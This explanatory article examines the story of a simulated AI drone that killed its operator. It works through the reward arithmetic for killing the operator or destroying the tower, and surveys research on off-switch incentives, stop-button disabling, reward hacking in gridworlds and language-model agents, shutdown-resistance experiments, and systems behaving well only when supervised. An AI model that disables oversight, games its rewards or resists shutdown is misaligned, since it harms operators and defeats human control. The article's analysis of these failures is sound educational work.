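The headline matters as much as the text. SEE Check found two Balkan sites that reported the denial in their articles, but their headlines still said that a drone had killed its operator or attacked its own side. Knight's (2023) article for WIRED magazine, *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, put the correction in the headline, so even a screenshot of the headline would include it.

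## Would an AI drone behave this way, and does the story still prove anything?

A drone trained only on points could learn to attack its operator, but probably only if its designers let it fire whenever nobody objects. If it needs approval for every strike, it gains nothing by killing the operator. It is unclear from Hamilton's account which kind of drone he had in mind. The story fairly illustrates how a scoring rule can go wrong, but it is not evidence that a military drone has ever behaved this way.

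### What the points reward

In reinforcement learning, a system starts out acting more or less at random. The training program adds or subtracts points after each action, and the system adjusts its estimates of how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation. Over many attempts it increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates, but it occasionally tries a random one in case that scores better. It doesn't need to understand what an operator is. If its total rises after it hits a certain building, it will tend to hit that building again.

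Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth 10 points each, the drone may fire unless the operator says no, and the operator refuses three of the strikes. A drone that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. A drone that kills the operator at the start gets no refusals, destroys all ten sites and earns 100. If the trainers take off 50 points for killing the operator, that total drops to 50, and obeying scores higher. But destroying the communication tower also blocks the refusals and carries no penalty, so a drone that does this still earns 100.

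If every strike needs a "yes", no permission arrives once the operator is dead or cut off, and the drone earns 0.

| What the drone does | Silence counts as permission | Every strike needs a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator at the start, no penalty | 100 | 0 |
| Kills the operator at the start, 50-point penalty | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower at the start | 100 | 0 |

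The size of the penalty also matters. The three refused sites are worth 30 points, so with any penalty below 30, the drone would still score higher by killing the operator. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that the drone could quickly make up for "a couple negative points" with the points it gained afterwards.

The published wording supports both designs. The Society's summary, as quoted by Willison, had the human giving the "final go/no go", which sounds like a drone that needs a "yes". But in Hamilton's story the drone attacks the tower to block the operator's refusals, which helps only if the drone may fire by default. A drone that needs a "yes" would also have to fake an approval.

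The Air Force has tested AI with less human control than either design. In 2020 it tested AI software on a U-2 spy plane and deliberately included no manual override, "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", according to a spokesman quoted by Fortune (2020). Because nobody could overrule the software, the test did not create the incentive described in the story, where the drone kills an operator who overrules it.

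Better scoring is harder to write than it looks. The trainers could give the drone 10 points for leaving a refused site alone, which would raise the score for obeying to 100 and remove the gain from silencing the operator. But the drone could then collect points by proposing targets the operator was sure to refuse. A constraint outside the scoring, such as making the weapon physically unable to fire without a "yes", avoids that problem.

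### What else the trainers would need

A system can only learn from actions it can try. The simulator would have to contain an operator and a tower that a missile can destroy. The operator would have to refuse some strikes during training, and destroying the operator or the tower would have to stop the refusals. The drone would also have to hit one of them by chance, often enough for the extra points to change its estimates.

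In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) built a simple simulation that met conditions like these. Their agent, the learning program that chose the moves, earned points for standing on one square of a grid while a simulated human walked around and sometimes pressed a stop button, which the agent could disable. If the human never pressed the button during training, the agent never learned to disable it, even when interruptions began later and reduced its score by more than two-fifths. But if the human pressed it throughout the 10,000 training trials, the agent learned to make a detour to disable the button first.

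Riedl and Harrison listed "disabling the human operator" among the actions that could benefit an agent in the same way. Hamilton told a story with a very similar plot about six years later. However, their agent disabled a button on a grid, and only because they had given it an action for doing so.

Some pseudonymous commenters on Slashdot, whose expertise nobody can check, also doubted the plot and raised more detailed objections than Shanahan. One argued that a system would find the trick only after a great many runs, most of the early ones incoherent, and that no sensible trainer would include blowing up a tower among the drone's possible actions. Another wondered why the simulation had no "bright red line" between friends and enemies. A third replied that even very basic systems find strange ways to raise their scores, such as exploiting errors in a simulator's physics, and need no intelligence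 to do it.

The objection about the number of trials is weak, because computers can run huge numbers of simulated missions cheaply. The question about friends and enemies is a much stronger objection. A drone that can aim only at items on an approved target list can't hit the tower, however the simulation scores its actions. A drone that chooses its own aiming points could hit it, but only if its designers had left out a very obvious safeguard.

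### Where the idea comes from

Nothing connects Hamilton's story to a particular paper, but researchers had worked on the underlying problem for years. In a 1951 radio address, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later writers asked whether a machine with a goal would let people turn it off.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave one answer, using an imagined warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still care more about the boxes outside. A robot that could disable its stop button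 might learn to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that some learning methods avoid the problem. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the system will make the best possible move next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. Forced moves therefore don't count against the action that came before them. Sarsa, a related method, uses the move that actually came next, so interruptions do affect its estimates, but a small change fixes this. The proof assumes that the system keeps exploring every option and that interruptions are forced moves.

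Those conditions matter, because Riedl and Harrison's agent also used Q-learning and still learned to disable the button, probably because each interruption left it some distance from the square where it earned points, which it counted as a loss.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the incentive to bypass a person. A robot can act at once, wait for a person to allow or stop the action, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 and expects the person to allow it seven times out of ten. Waiting is then worth 7 on average, while acting at once is worth 10. Hamilton's drone is in this position because its scoring makes every site worth 10 points, whatever the operator thinks.

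The result changes if the robot is unsure what the person wants and treats a refusal as information. Suppose a strike has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20, perhaps because civilians are nearby. The operator can tell which it is. Firing at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting for the operator's decision is worth 7, because the operator stops the harmful strikes. In general, if U is the value of the action, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average with every harmful case replaced by 0. That is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do without asking.

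This depends on the person deciding well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, as a distant operator and a drone often would. The AI can then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational.

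In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to a broader version of the argument, that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. He argues that avoiding shutdown may help with one goal, but a system can have several, and respect for what people want may be one of them. This objection hardly affects Hamilton's drone, which gets points for only one thing, but it is a good reason not to treat the drone as a model for AI systems in general.

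### Systems that really did exploit their points

The more general fault, where a system collects points but misses the purpose of the task, is well documented. The best-known case is from 2016, when OpenAI researchers described an agent they had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race, and it scored about 20% higher than human players, as IoT World Today recalled in its article on Hamilton's drone.

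*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the boat race into one of a set of small test worlds. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, and it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow as by sailing laps.

Another of these worlds is closer to Hamilton's story. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the way, it must cross a square that has a 50% chance of interrupting it and holding it there until the 100-step run ends. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. An agent that ignores the button averages less than −25 points, while one that presses it scores 50 minus the number of steps it takes. The scoring therefore favours pressing the button, although the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

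Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these worlds into text and gave them to language models. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. This is a less clear case of cheating than it looks, because the researchers had not told the model what earned points, and its loop earned fewer points than Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by sailing laps.

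Their training experiments are better evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the points, the points went up, but a hidden score measuring what the designers wanted didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models settled on the first strategy that scored well and never found the safer one. Larger models and changes to the prompts didn't solve the problem.

The researchers also found a model that behaved well for the wrong reason. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score in the off-switch world because it mistook the interruption square for an object to pick up and walked straight into it. The researchers discovered this by reading the record of its moves and reasoning. There is no such record for the drone, because it existed only in a colonel's talk.

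Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that some leading language models resisted shutdown in some artificial situations, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended the resistance. Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The experiments tested other systems, so they are not evidence that the test Hamilton described took place.

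### Does the danger stand without the test?

Hamilton thought so, and Spencer Ackerman, the journalist who writes Forever Wars, agreed. Ackerman worried about mundane malfunctions rather than a Skynet. He compared the danger to Elon Musk's self-driving cars braking when they change lanes, a malfunction that would be much worse in a weapon. He argued that the Pentagon and the technology industry are developing military machine learning at a disorienting speed and justify it as a race with China.

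Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics of war at Ghent University, drew almost the opposite lesson. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argued that even if the Air Force had run the simulation and the drone had attacked its operator, the test would have served its purpose. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons, and the engineers would have to fix it or abandon it.

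Wood's larger worry was that public outrage over failed tests would lead developers to hide them. He described six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as the planes crossed the International Date Line. The makers fixed the fault quickly. He wrote that a company under enough pressure never to show a mistake might hide such a fault by keeping its aircraft away from the date line, and the fault would remain until the aircraft had to cross it in a war.

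Wood is right that a simulated failure is no reason to abandon a project. He is also right that critics who cited the story as proof of the need for human control partly missed the point, since the drone in it already had a human controller. But he is too confident that testing would catch the problem. In Hamilton's plot, the first repair only moves the attack from the operator to the tower. Riedl and Harrison's agent never touched the button if nobody had interrupted it in training, so a test without interruptions would have missed the problem. Leike and colleagues say a capable system could learn to behave well only while supervised, and they compare this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

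Ackerman's argument has a different weakness. Showing that the Pentagon is adopting AI recklessly requires evidence from its contracts, its test results and the failures of its actual systems, and Hamilton's judgement cannot replace that evidence.

Hamilton was right that nobody needs to run an experiment to find the loophole, since the arithmetic with ten missile sites shows it. A made-up example can illustrate a mechanism like this, and one consistent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a human veto always gives enough protection. But it isn't evidence that the behaviour occurs, because its author decides how the simulator works, which safeguards are missing and what the drone does. In a real experiment, the researchers choose the set-up but not the result, and others can count the attacks, change the scoring and run it again.

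An AI-guided Russian drone reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*), but it had not turned against its operator.
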